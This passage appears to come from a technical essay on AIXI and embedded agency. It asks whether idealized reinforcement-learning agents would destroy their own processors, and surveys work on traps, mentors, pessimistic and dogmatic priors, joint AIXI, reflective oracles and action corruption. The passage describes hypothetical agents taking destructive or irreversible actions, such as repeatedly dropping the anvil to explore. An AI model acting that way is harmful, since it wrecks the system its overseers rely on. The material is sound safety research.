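The supervisor could instead expose the robot to real damage in small amounts. Xia would hold a magnet to one fuse and let AIXI notice that its right arm slows down. She would also install a scanner that reports the states of the robot's transistors to AIXI as percepts. Hutter expects an agent to learn much of this unaided. Wyeth summarised Hutter's view in the comments on the dialogue, writing that the agent would form a model of itself by watching its actions through its camera, as people see their own hands when they write. Wyeth added that the model might leave out the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions.

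Bensinger replies that no amount of such data will give AIXI the missing hypothesis. AIXI can predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still assume that its future actions will follow from its present memories, because that assumption is part of its definition. He is right that AIXI won't come to see the hardware as the source of its choices, but it can learn more from harmless damage about the consequences of an accident than he acknowledges.

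In Dai's environment $E$, AIXI's actions keep appearing at the output port after the processor has failed. In $D$, they have an effect only while the processor works. Experience cannot distinguish between them as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose a supervisor disables only the part of the processor that drives the output port, for ten seconds. AIXI chooses to raise the arm, and the arm does not move. $E$ predicted that it would move, so $E$ loses all its weight, while $D$ loses none.

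A hypothesis that still predicts the anvil is harmless must now explain why control lapsed during the fault but would survive a complete wreck. Bensinger points out that some people believe something similar about themselves: they accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind, but think that complete destruction lets it escape to a better place. For AIXI, such an exception makes the program longer. If it adds $j$ bits to $D$, the odds against the resulting hypothesis are $2^j$ to one. A robot that already earns 0.8 can gain at most 0.2, so even odds would be enough to deter it. The dangerous hypothesis may have been shorter than $D$ before the lesson, but this one is longer.

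AIXI cannot learn the lesson about the part of the processor that makes its choices. If the supervisor pauses that part, AIXI makes no choices and receives no percepts during the pause, and afterwards it finds only that the clock has jumped forward. It can therefore still believe that its actions enter the world at the output stage, and that an anvil that crushed the rest of the processor but missed that stage would be harmless. Lessons about memory have a similar weakness, because the robot may forget them along with everything else.

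A commenter called Armok_GoB proposed that AIXI could learn about its own destruction from the pauses. AIXI would learn that its output sets only a tiny voltage, and that time skips forward whenever someone cuts the voltage. It would then expect its destruction to be a skip that lasts until the universe ends. A skip alone doesn't reduce AIXI's reward, because the next percept counts as the next step however late it arrives. Armok_GoB therefore also assumed a prior in which everything ends after a certain time on the world's clock, rather than after a certain number of AIXI's steps.

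### Watching a twin, or losing one machine of several

People can learn about their own mortality by watching others die, because they count themselves among a class of similar beings. Bensinger argues that AIXI cannot count itself as a member of such a class. A commenter called matheist disagreed, suggesting that two identical agents with cameras could learn to recognise each other if they first watched themselves in mirrors. Another commenter, cromulented, replied that this would not teach them about death, because the destruction of a twin is just another input to the observer, whose own percepts continue. Matheist then proposed adding a cable through which several copies of AIXItl could read one another's percepts. After some years, one of them might find that the simplest program explains its own percepts in the same way as those of the machines around it. If an anvil then fell on one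 machine, the others would read garbage from its cable and avoid anvils.

Even against this stronger version, the environments $E$ and $D$ support cromulented's side. Both describe the twin by ordinary physics, so both predict that an anvil will stop it and that its cable will carry garbage. They differ only in what happens at the observer's own output port, so seeing twins crushed, however many, doesn't change the odds between $E$ and $D$. For matheist's idea to work, a single rule for all the machines would have to make the program shorter, but the physics in $E$ already covers the twin without making the program longer. An approximation of AIXI that has not worked out the physics may do better here, because it has to rely on rough generalisations, and "machines like these stop working when something crushes them" could be one of the shortest.

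The commenter itaibn0 changed the set-up so that a single AIXI runs on several machines that are in different places and share all their data. When one machine is destroyed, AIXI finds that it can no longer see or act in that place. Another commenter, lmm, said that to AIXI this might look like a magic building in New York whose destruction leaves the city black and unresponsive, with similar buildings in other cities. But lmm asked why AIXI should care. Itaibn0 answered that if losing a machine doesn't make AIXI's goals harder to achieve, no agent in its position should care, embedded or not.

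Suppose AIXI has machines in four cities, and each city contributes 0.2 to a total reward of 0.8 per step. An anvil crushes the New York machine but leaves the cable to its arm intact. The reward falls to 0.6, and another machine's camera shows that the New York arm has stopped. This evidence rules out any hypothesis on which AIXI's actions would still affect that arm. Unlike the lessons in the laboratory, it also shows what happens when a whole machine is destroyed, including the part that computes choices. AIXI can receive this evidence because the other three machines are still running.

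AIXI would then need a rule that makes the last machine an exception in order to believe that it can be crushed safely, and the exception again takes extra bits. Bensinger argued that AIXI would not expect zeros forever, since every past run of zeros had eventually ended. The loss of a machine weakens this argument, because one part of AIXI's percepts has already gone blank and stayed blank, and expecting the same of the rest is only a modest extrapolation.

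AIXI still hasn't learned that it would stop choosing when the last machine is lost. It expects blank observations and zero reward, which is enough to make it guard the machine. It learns to expect this only if the reward falls with each loss. If a supervisor sends the full reward by radio however many machines are left, AIXI learns only that it has fewer arms. Itaibn0 also limited the claim to the loss of machines. If someone cuts the cables between them, one agent becomes several, and he thought it unclear whether they would learn to behave sensibly.

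### Two doors

Bensinger cites the fact that humans do not drop anvils on their own heads as evidence that seeing oneself as part of the world helps. Cyan, a statistician, replied that such mistakes would long since have maimed or killed Cyan's own children if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger agreed, and said that the right design might be necessary but not sufficient. Children are embedded agents, so at least some of the danger does not come from Cartesian dualism.

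The difficulty comes from traps, which are situations where the reward stays low whatever the agent does next. Imagine a corridor with two identical doors that lock behind whoever goes through. Behind one door the reward is 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it is always 0. The good door is on the left in version A of the world and on the right in version B. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this kind of choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

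Until the agent opens a door, its percepts are the same in both versions, so it has to use the same policy in both. If it goes left with probability $p$ and right otherwise, its expected reward per step is

$$V_A=p,\qquad V_B=1-p$$

These add up to 1, so at least one of them is no greater than 1/2, although an agent that knew the version would get 1 in either. If the agent can also stay in the corridor for a reward of 0.4 per step, it can be sure of avoiding the trap, but it gives up 0.6 per step forever. Neither more intelligence nor a better understanding of its own hardware helps. A prior that favours the left door does as much harm in version B as it does good in version A.

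The anvil is also a trap, and the anonymous specialist was right that any learner might drop it out of ignorance. But AIXI has a further problem, which even a complete and correct account of the physics might not solve. Such an account would solve the problem of the doors for any learner, because it would include what lies behind them. An embedded agent that had the account and knew which machine it runs on could also work out that the anvil will stop it. AIXI could receive the same account and still divide its belief between $E$ and $D$, which contain the same physics and differ only in where AIXI's actions enter.

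### Agents that try everything

Much work on reinforcement learning avoids traps by assuming an ergodic environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. An agent can then recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and study agents that are guaranteed to learn well in any environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments $\nu$, with probability 1,

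$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\big)=0$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$ is the value of the agent's policy after its history $h_t$, and $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)$ is the best value still possible from there. An agent in a trap meets this standard because nothing it could do would be any better. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between these values, averaged over time, goes to zero.

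The main theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment brings close to the maximum reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable way of acting for $k$ steps would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. Theorem 1 states that with a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. Theorem 2 is a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents.

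If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will at some point either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of this ability incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. They note that even a pen gives a person the means.

The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose that a robot keeps finding itself near an anvil, drops it on its own head exactly $n$ times, and then never does so again. Some computable environment behaves just like the true one until drop number $n+1$ and then gives the maximum reward for ever. The robot never makes that drop, so it perceives and does the same things in both environments. In the environment with the hidden reward, it therefore repeatedly passes up a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the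 value it gets instead stays some distance below 1, so the shortfall never shrinks to zero, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot must therefore keep dropping the anvil as long as the opportunity recurs. If each drop has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 drops and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

This argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes about itself. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, because the theorem holds whether it means that all later rewards are 0 or that later percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. An asymptotically optimal agent has to resolve questions such as whether it could fly if it jumped from high enough. One of the researchers wondered this about himself as a child. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity.

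AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal, can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a similar agent that chooses between two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever, which has a prior probability of one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops trying it. Yudkowsky's phrase "just to see what happens" therefore fits asymptotically optimal agents better than AIXI. But AIXI could still drop an anvil on itself if it expected to gain reward by doing so.

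### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues compare their result to how parents raise children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are recoverable, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. They then hope that the child will judge unfamiliar risks correctly for the rest of her life. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor instead of exploring on its own.

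At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs. It is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn a lot about the environment or the mentor's policy by watching. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it lets the mentor choose goes to zero. In the long run, its value is at least as high as that of the mentor's policy. Both results require that Mentee gives little weight to rewards beyond a bounded distance into the future, and that its prior includes the mentor's actual policy.

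Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

However, Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, not that Mentee is safe overall. When it acts on its own, it maximises expected reward over a mixture of environments, as AIXI does, and those environments also receive its actions from outside. If its mentor has never dropped an anvil on a processor, Mentee has learned nothing that distinguishes $E$ from $D$. If it also gives enough weight to $E$, and dropping the anvil brings a small improvement in $E$, it will drop the anvil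 without treating this as exploration. A sensible mentor would forbid this, but Mentee asks the mentor only when it expects to learn something from the mentor's behaviour.

Other agents ask a mentor for help because a situation is unfamiliar. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and aim to maximise the product of these payoffs. They show that, in general, an algorithm must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. For example, if the agent in the corridor meets a new pair of doors every day, and a coin toss decides each time which is the trap, earlier answers don't help. An agent that guesses on ten of the days survives with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn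 if mistakes were harmless, Plaut and colleagues show that both the rate of asking and the shortfall in safety compared with the mentor can approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They assume that what is safe in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. If a situation is a list of $n$ numbers, they require that

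$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. The left side is the difference it makes in situation $s$ if the agent uses the action it learned in $s'$ and not the one the mentor would choose in $s$. The algorithm first predicts the mentor's action. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If this situation is close enough, the agent acts on its prediction, and otherwise it asks.

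Plaut and colleagues measure success by regret, which is the total reward the mentor would earn minus the total the agent would earn from the same starting point. This is a much stricter test than asymptotic optimality. An agent that walks into the trap while its mentor takes the good door adds almost 1 to its regret with every step that follows. They prove that the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks its mentor for help both go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, even if some errors are irreversible and the agent never sees the same situation twice. They know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for infinitely many situations.

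The agent's average regret shrinks slowly, in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ if we leave out constants and a logarithmic factor, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe the situation. Over a million steps, this factor is about 0.03 if $n$ is 1, but about 0.53 if $n$ is 10. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to the unsolved problem of detecting when an input is unlike a system's training data. The robot would have to recognize that an anvil above its own processor is a very different situation from an anvil above a workbench, even if the two camera images look much alike. Plaut and colleagues leave for later work a learner that becomes more careful after bad but survivable experiences, such as food poisoning, which is the kind of lesson Xia had in mind.

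Even so, this learner is better protected from the anvil than Mentee, because it never compares expected rewards. It always takes either the mentor's action or the action it predicts the mentor would take, so the extra reward expected under $E$ does not influence it, and it does not need an accurate model of what an anvil would do to its processor. Unlike Mentee, it cannot look for ways to outperform its mentor. But Mentee can do so only by acting on its own estimates of reward, and its estimate for the anvil may be wrong.

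## Whether a different prior or hypothesis class can prevent it

Before an accident, experience cannot change the odds between hypothesis $E$, in which AIXI's actions still have an effect after an anvil crushes the processor, and hypothesis $D$, in which they don't. The prior sets those odds, so a designer might try to protect the robot by choosing a better prior. More drastically, the designer could replace AIXI's hypotheses with ones that also describe where its actions come from.

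### Telling the agent which machine to protect

An early reply to Yudkowsky's comment proposed building a sense of self into the prior. AIXI would start out believing that if certain parts of the physical world are destroyed, all its later rewards will be zero. It would not have to understand why. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so expecting no reward would deter it as much as expecting death.

Wyeth later objected that this is hard to formalize, since AIXI doesn't assume our laws of physics and its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. One program might simulate particles, while another might represent the processor as a single dot on a map of the laboratory. A third might predict each camera image from patterns in earlier images, with nothing in its memory that stands for a processor. The designer would have to find the processor separately in each of infinitely many programs whose parts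 are unlabeled.

A designer can avoid looking inside the programs by stating the rule in terms of actions and percepts. For example, the rule could end all reward if the robot opens its hand while the hand's sensor reads more than 50 kilograms and the camera shows the processor's casing below. Such a rule can be attached to any environment program, but it covers only dangers that the designer thought of and that the robot's sensors can detect.

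### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how much a rule about actions can achieve. They take any computable policy $\pi$ and construct an environment $\nu$ that produces the same percepts as AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever, which they call hell. They then define a new mixture

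$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. As long as the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so $\nu$ keeps its share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ indefinitely. Disobedience earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell can make AIXI conform to any ideology.

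Suppose caution gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an experiment gives 1 per step unless it is fatal, in which case it gives 0. As with the jump from the cliff, AIXI abstains if it assigns a probability above 50 per cent to the experiment being fatal. Suppose the usual mixture puts this probability at only 10 per cent, so AIXI would go ahead. The designer now adds a $\nu$ in which any departure from caution is fatal, with $\varepsilon=1/8$. This $\nu$ gets 8/9 of the weight in the new mixture, which raises the probability of death to 90 per cent and lowers the value of the experiment to 0.1. AIXI therefore abstains and never discovers that the experiment was probably harmless.

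This changes program lengths only slightly. The environment $\nu$ takes one bit to encode, and every other program becomes four bits longer. Such a change hardly affects a sequence predictor, because switching to another universal machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no comparable guarantee, since it may never see the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief about an action it hasn't tried.

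The protection fails when caution earns the robot little reward. If a fault reduces that reward to 0.05 per step, the experiment has a higher expected value than caution, even though the robot is still 90 per cent sure that running it would be fatal.

The same device can enforce any computable policy, including one that drops an anvil at noon. For every such policy, some universal prior brings AIXI's expected reward as close as we like to the policy's in every environment. If AIXI counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps, some prior makes it copy the policy exactly for that long. So whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on which universal machine defines its prior.

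Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps indifferent between all actions. Each program begins with a random key of $m$ bits, which scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all the keys, every action leads to the same percepts, so the agent has no reason to prefer leaving the anvil alone and can never learn such a reason. Leike and Hutter consider this prior unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

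The dogmatic prior requires a complete policy $\pi$, which is a serious drawback because a designer who already had a program that acts safely in every situation could just run it. The designer could instead punish only a few kinds of action, but would then have to know which ones are dangerous.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that can avoid dangers its designer never listed. It ranks its environment models by their current weight and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among the models on this list, $\mathcal M^\beta$:

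$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

Suppose, in the earlier choice between the cautious option and the experiment, that only one model predicts death. If its weight is more than $1-\beta$, it must be on the list, because the other models' weights add up to less than $\beta$. The worst case is then 0 for the experiment and 0.5 for the cautious option, so the agent abstains from the experiment.

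| Agent | Probability of death above which it is certain to abstain |
|---|---|
| AIXI | 50% |
| Pessimist with $\beta=0.95$ | 5% |
| Pessimist with $\beta=0.999$ | 0.1% |

This also changes the choice between $E$ and $D$. If $D$ is 10 bits longer and there are no other models, it has about 0.1 per cent of the weight. An improvement in reward of about 0.0008 under $E$ was enough for AIXI to drop the anvil. A pessimist with $\beta=0.9995$ keeps $D$ on its list and does not drop the anvil, however much reward $E$ predicts.

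Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also has a mentor. At each step, the agent samples one model of the environment and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever every plan has a worst-case value of 0. This often happens when $\beta$ is very close to 1, because the list then includes models in which even leaving the anvil alone leads to hell.

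Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $B$ be such an event, and assume that a program can recognise it from the actions and percepts within certain limits on time and memory. Let $\mu_B$ be a copy of the true environment $\mu$ in which all rewards are 0 once $B$ has happened, and let $w(\mu_B)$ be its prior weight. The probability that the agent ever causes $B$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

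$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_B)}$$

Until $B$ happens, $\mu_B$ and $\mu$ make the same predictions, so the weight of $\mu_B$ stays a fixed fraction of the weight of $\mu$. Unlucky observations can lower the weight of the true environment, but the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one in a hundred. As long as $\mu_B$ is on the list, every plan that would immediately cause $B$ has a worst case of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

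The theorem applies well to the anvil problem because $B$ can be the act of dropping an anvil on the robot's own processor, as long as some program could recognise the act from the history. Nobody has to write that program or tell the agent that $B$ is bad. The agent also doesn't need to understand what would happen to it afterwards, because the theorem concerns only whether it chooses the action. It could not represent death as missing probability anyway, because the models in this theorem never run out of percepts. Mentee, an earlier agent that also learns from a mentor, lacks this protection because it maximises expected reward.

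However, the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If describing $\mu_B$ takes 100 bits, $1-\beta$ must be below about $10^{-32}$ to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight before the agent takes over. If $\mu$ has reached a weight of one half and the rule about $B$ adds 20 bits, $1-\beta$ can be as large as about $5\times10^{-9}$.

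The agent is just as suspicious of good events that have never happened before. If it is meant to cure a disease, it may never try a treatment its mentor has not tried. Cohen and Hutter report that an earlier experiment by Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful in simpler environments. But they prove that their agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent chooses the better reward more than half the time in the long run.

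The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor crushes a spare processor and the rewards continue, this refutes the rule that crushing any processor ends all reward. It doesn't refute a narrower rule about the robot's own processor, but that rule probably takes more bits to state and so needs a higher $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter also give no practical algorithm for a powerful pessimist.

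### Predicting one's own actions

The pessimist still receives its actions from outside every model it considers. The variant of AIXI that assigns probabilities to its own actions, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, removes this separation. A single universal distribution $\xi_U$ generates the whole history, so each hypothesis is a program that prints the agent's actions as well as its percepts. To plan, joint AIXI uses the probability of the next percept given the history $h$ and an action $a_t$:

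$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}$$

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, so the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, anvils are fatal and robots drop them 1 per cent of the time. In the other, anvils are harmless and robots drop them half the time. When the agent considers dropping the anvil, the weight of the harmless hypothesis rises from 50 to 98 per cent, because robots drop anvils fifty times as often in that world. Other hypotheses would have the opposite effect, such as one in which only faulty robots drop anvils and the anvils then destroy them.

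Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice, with no observations. They adapt an earlier result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the actual rewards tends to zero (Theorem 7). AIXI's own mixture cannot fail in this way, because it includes the copying rule as a separate environment. If that rule takes 10 bits, the mixture always assigns the actual rewards a probability of at least 1/1024. Joint AIXI's mixture therefore doesn't always stay above some fixed fraction of AIXI's (Theorem 8).

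In this result, an adversary who can see the predictions of $\xi_U$ chooses the actions. At infinitely many steps, the adversary makes $\xi_U$ assign the correct reward a probability some distance below 1. If that probability is 0.9 each time, then after 50 such steps $\xi_U$ assigns the whole series of rewards a probability of at most about 0.5 per cent.

Normalising joint AIXI's mixture repairs this in deterministic environments. If such an environment is in AIXI's class and the percepts never end, the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the actual next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions (Theorem 11). Wyeth and Hutter think the result probably does not extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

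Normalisation changes only how the missing probability is treated. If the normalised probability of the correct reward tends to 1 in the copying environment, the original mixture must give almost no probability to the wrong reward. Together, the two results therefore show that the shortfall at the adversary's chosen steps is missing probability. On the death reading, joint AIXI has learned which reward would follow each action, but it repeatedly assigns a non-negligible probability to death in an environment where it cannot die. Normalisation removes this error, but it also leaves the agent unable to represent death as the end of its percepts.

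The failures occur only when an adversary chooses the actions, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own. In the copying environment the best action is always 1, and an endless series of ones is easy to predict. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments, and they do not prove that it destroys itself.

Joint AIXI can represent its own destruction better than AIXI can. Dai's program $P$, which computes the whole universe, fits into AIXI's class only with a patch for the actions. $P$ can be a hypothesis in joint AIXI's class once it has a way to read the robot's actions and percepts off the simulated machine. When the simulated processor breaks, $P$ prints no further action.

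But the planning formula discards this information. To evaluate the future after the anvil has fallen, joint AIXI calculates what would follow each action it might take next. Any hypothesis that predicts no next action then has probability zero and drops out.

Suppose a robot that earns 0.8 per step considers dropping the anvil. It gives 99 per cent of the weight to a hypothesis on which the drop brings one more reward of 0.8 and no further action, and 1 per cent to one on which the robot survives and earns 1 per step from then on. After the first reward, joint AIXI's plan relies entirely on the second hypothesis, so it drops the anvil. If the first hypothesis ended with a missing percept immediately after the drop, the drop would be worth only 0.01 per step and the robot would refuse. This is the mistake Papineau called premature renormalisation, which the robot with the lottery ticket also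 made. (The weights are invented, and Wyeth and Hutter's theorems do not cover this case.)

### Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI and joint AIXI are both too hard to compute to appear in their own hypothesis classes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes a way around this, using programs that can consult an oracle about the probable output of other programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own next output and then print the opposite, but the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random in such borderline cases. Reflective AIXI uses these programs as hypotheses, so an environment can contain a machine that runs the agent, and the agent can predict that an anvil will stop that machine. But the oracle may prevent hypotheses from representing death as an end to percepts. *Solomonoff Induction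 with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes how the oracle completes a program that gets stuck, by distributing the missing probability over the possible next symbols. Once completed, the program $F$, which stops printing percepts when the processor breaks, would predict more percepts after the accident, possibly with high rewards. Reflective AIXI can still expect a death-state with a reward of 0, but only if its prior gives that hypothesis enough weight.

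Reflective oracles solve the copying problem. The copying rule predicts the rewards but not the actions, so Kusum constructs a hypothesis that uses the rule for the rewards and the predictor's own forecasts for everything else. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class, so the predictor cannot do much worse than it, even if an adversary chooses the actions. For a rule of 20 bits, the expected number of steps on which the forecast is wrong by more than 0.1 is at most about 700, ignoring a constant that depends on the predictor. The result also covers rules with randomness, such as a reward that matches the action 90 per cent of the time. But it applies to sequences that never end, so it doesn't show how well the agent foresees an ending.

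*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, which keeps separate mixtures over environments and over its own policy. It chooses the best next action on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as its policy mixture predicts, whereas AIXI assumes that it will always choose the best action. Self-AIXI can therefore expect to act badly after an accident, though not to stop acting, since its policies always return an action. Suppose it believes $E$, in which a robot that acts well after the drop earns 0.81 per step. If it gives 90 per cent probability to sending only useless actions after the drop, and these earn nothing, it expects only 0.081 per step from the drop and refuses. This expectation comes from its prior over policies, because its history contains no actions from after an anvil has fallen. Watching a twin break would not help, since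 only the agent's own actions update that prior. The caution may not last either. The paper proves, under assumptions about the policy class and about behaviour off policy, that Self-AIXI's expected reward according to $\xi$ approaches AIXI's. If $\xi$ continued to predict a gain from dropping the anvil, a permanent refusal would keep Self-AIXI's expected reward below AIXI's, so under those assumptions Self-AIXI would eventually become as willing as AIXI to drop it.

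### A universe that contains the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each hypothesis is a universe that describes the agent's policy together with its surroundings. The oracle allows the class to include the true universe, so the agent's predictions converge to the truth on the history it actually experiences. The paper is mostly about cooperation between similar agents, but joint prediction also affects the dispute between Dai and Freeman.

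In AIXI, a hypothesis does not have to predict the agent's actions, so $E$ loses no weight by receiving them from outside. If the hypotheses are whole universes, $E$ has to generate the actions too. Suppose the robot has two possible actions and $E$ treats each choice as a coin toss. $E$ then loses half its weight at every step relative to a universe whose physics predicts the choice. After 100 actions, the odds have shifted against $E$ by a factor of about $10^{30}$, even if the robot has had no accident. Freeman expected that enough experience of physics would lead AIXI to treat its actions as part of nature, and experience can have that effect in a class of universes.

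A rival hypothesis can still use ordinary physics to predict every action until an anvil falls, and then predict that the robot will keep acting without its processor. Experience before the accident cannot rule this out, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until then. But the rival is now ordinary physics plus an exception, so it is longer than the hypothesis that the robot stops. Dai could plausibly claim the opposite about $E$ and $D$ in AIXI's class, because both needed a patch.

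Joint prediction also fills a gap in matheist's proposal about connected twins. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that universes with similar agents tend to have shorter descriptions, because the same piece of program can be reused for several agents. If a robot's twin stops acting when an anvil crushes it, the description of a universe in which the same accident spares the robot must include an exception for one of two similar machines.

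Better beliefs protect the agent only if it uses them in planning. An agent that evaluates each future by assuming it will take the best action there repeats joint AIXI's mistake, because that assumption rules out the universes in which it can no longer act. It could instead predict its own later actions, as Self-AIXI does, but also allow for the possibility that it will be unable to act. In the example with 99 per cent of the weight on destruction, a patient agent of this kind would value dropping the anvil at about 0.01 per step, compared with 0.8 for leaving it alone.

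## Interference with the agent's actions

Wyeth has proposed a way to protect AIXI that changes only how it treats its own past actions, not its prior or hypothesis class. The proposal starts with damage much milder than an anvil would cause. Suppose an engineer puts electrodes into the processor in the robot's chest, and for ten seconds the robot raises its left arm whenever it would have raised its right. This kind of interference, called action corruption, replaces the agent's chosen action with another before it takes effect. Wyeth points out that people who see electrodes in a brain change someone's behaviour can conclude that thinking is physical, and he asked whether AIXI could reach the same conclusion about itself.

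### Someone else's moves

The electrodes produce an off-policy history. On the usual definition, AIXI still takes the action with the highest expected reward after such a history.

But AIXI learns nothing about its processor from the odd actions. Its hypotheses assign no probability to actions, so an unexpected action isn't evidence for or against any of them. Wyeth compares AIXI to someone who sits in an armchair while a clumsy friend plays a video game. He sees every button the friend presses and everything on the screen. When the friend hands him the controller, he knows that the friend plays badly, but he can't infer anything about the rules of the game from that.

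*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a case, suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's processor and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to "just behave properly".

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step outside. In the room, useful actions earn 0.9 and useless ones earn 0, but the radiation replaces half of the robot's choices with useless actions. The robot would therefore average 0.45 per step in the room, so it should stay out. But AIXI's history shows only that useful actions earned 0.9 and useless ones earned 0. Because it intends to take useful actions, it expects to earn 0.9 per step in the room and goes in again, however many times this has gone wrong.

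### Which action the robot remembers

The anonymous specialist who answered Bensinger thought AIXI could already handle such interference. Suppose that from step 718 on, choosing action 1 has the effect of action 2. In his view, this defines another environment. AIXI will believe it took action 1 and will see the right arm stretch out where it expected the left. If a program can compute the distortion, some hypothesis in AIXI's class already includes it. If the distortion is uncomputable, AIXI will not understand what is happening, but neither will any computable agent. He said the same about distortions of the robot's sensors.

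This answer is correct if AIXI's history contains the action it chose. In the room with the radiation, the history contains the action that the robot carried out. Whether the robot can notice the interference depends on where it happens. A fault in the cable to the arm comes after the processor has stored its choice, so the robot remembers choosing one action and sees another. The same is true in the earlier lesson, where a supervisor disables the part of the processor that drives the output port. Electrodes in the part that makes the choice can change the action before the processor stores it, so the robot's memory matches what its camera shows and nothing looks wrong.

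The specialist also suggested thinking of AIXI as a policy that someone selects before the first step and the robot then follows. On that view, the percepts alone determine what AIXI should have chosen at every step, even if its memory contains something else. Wyeth turns this idea into a definition.

### Recomputing the past

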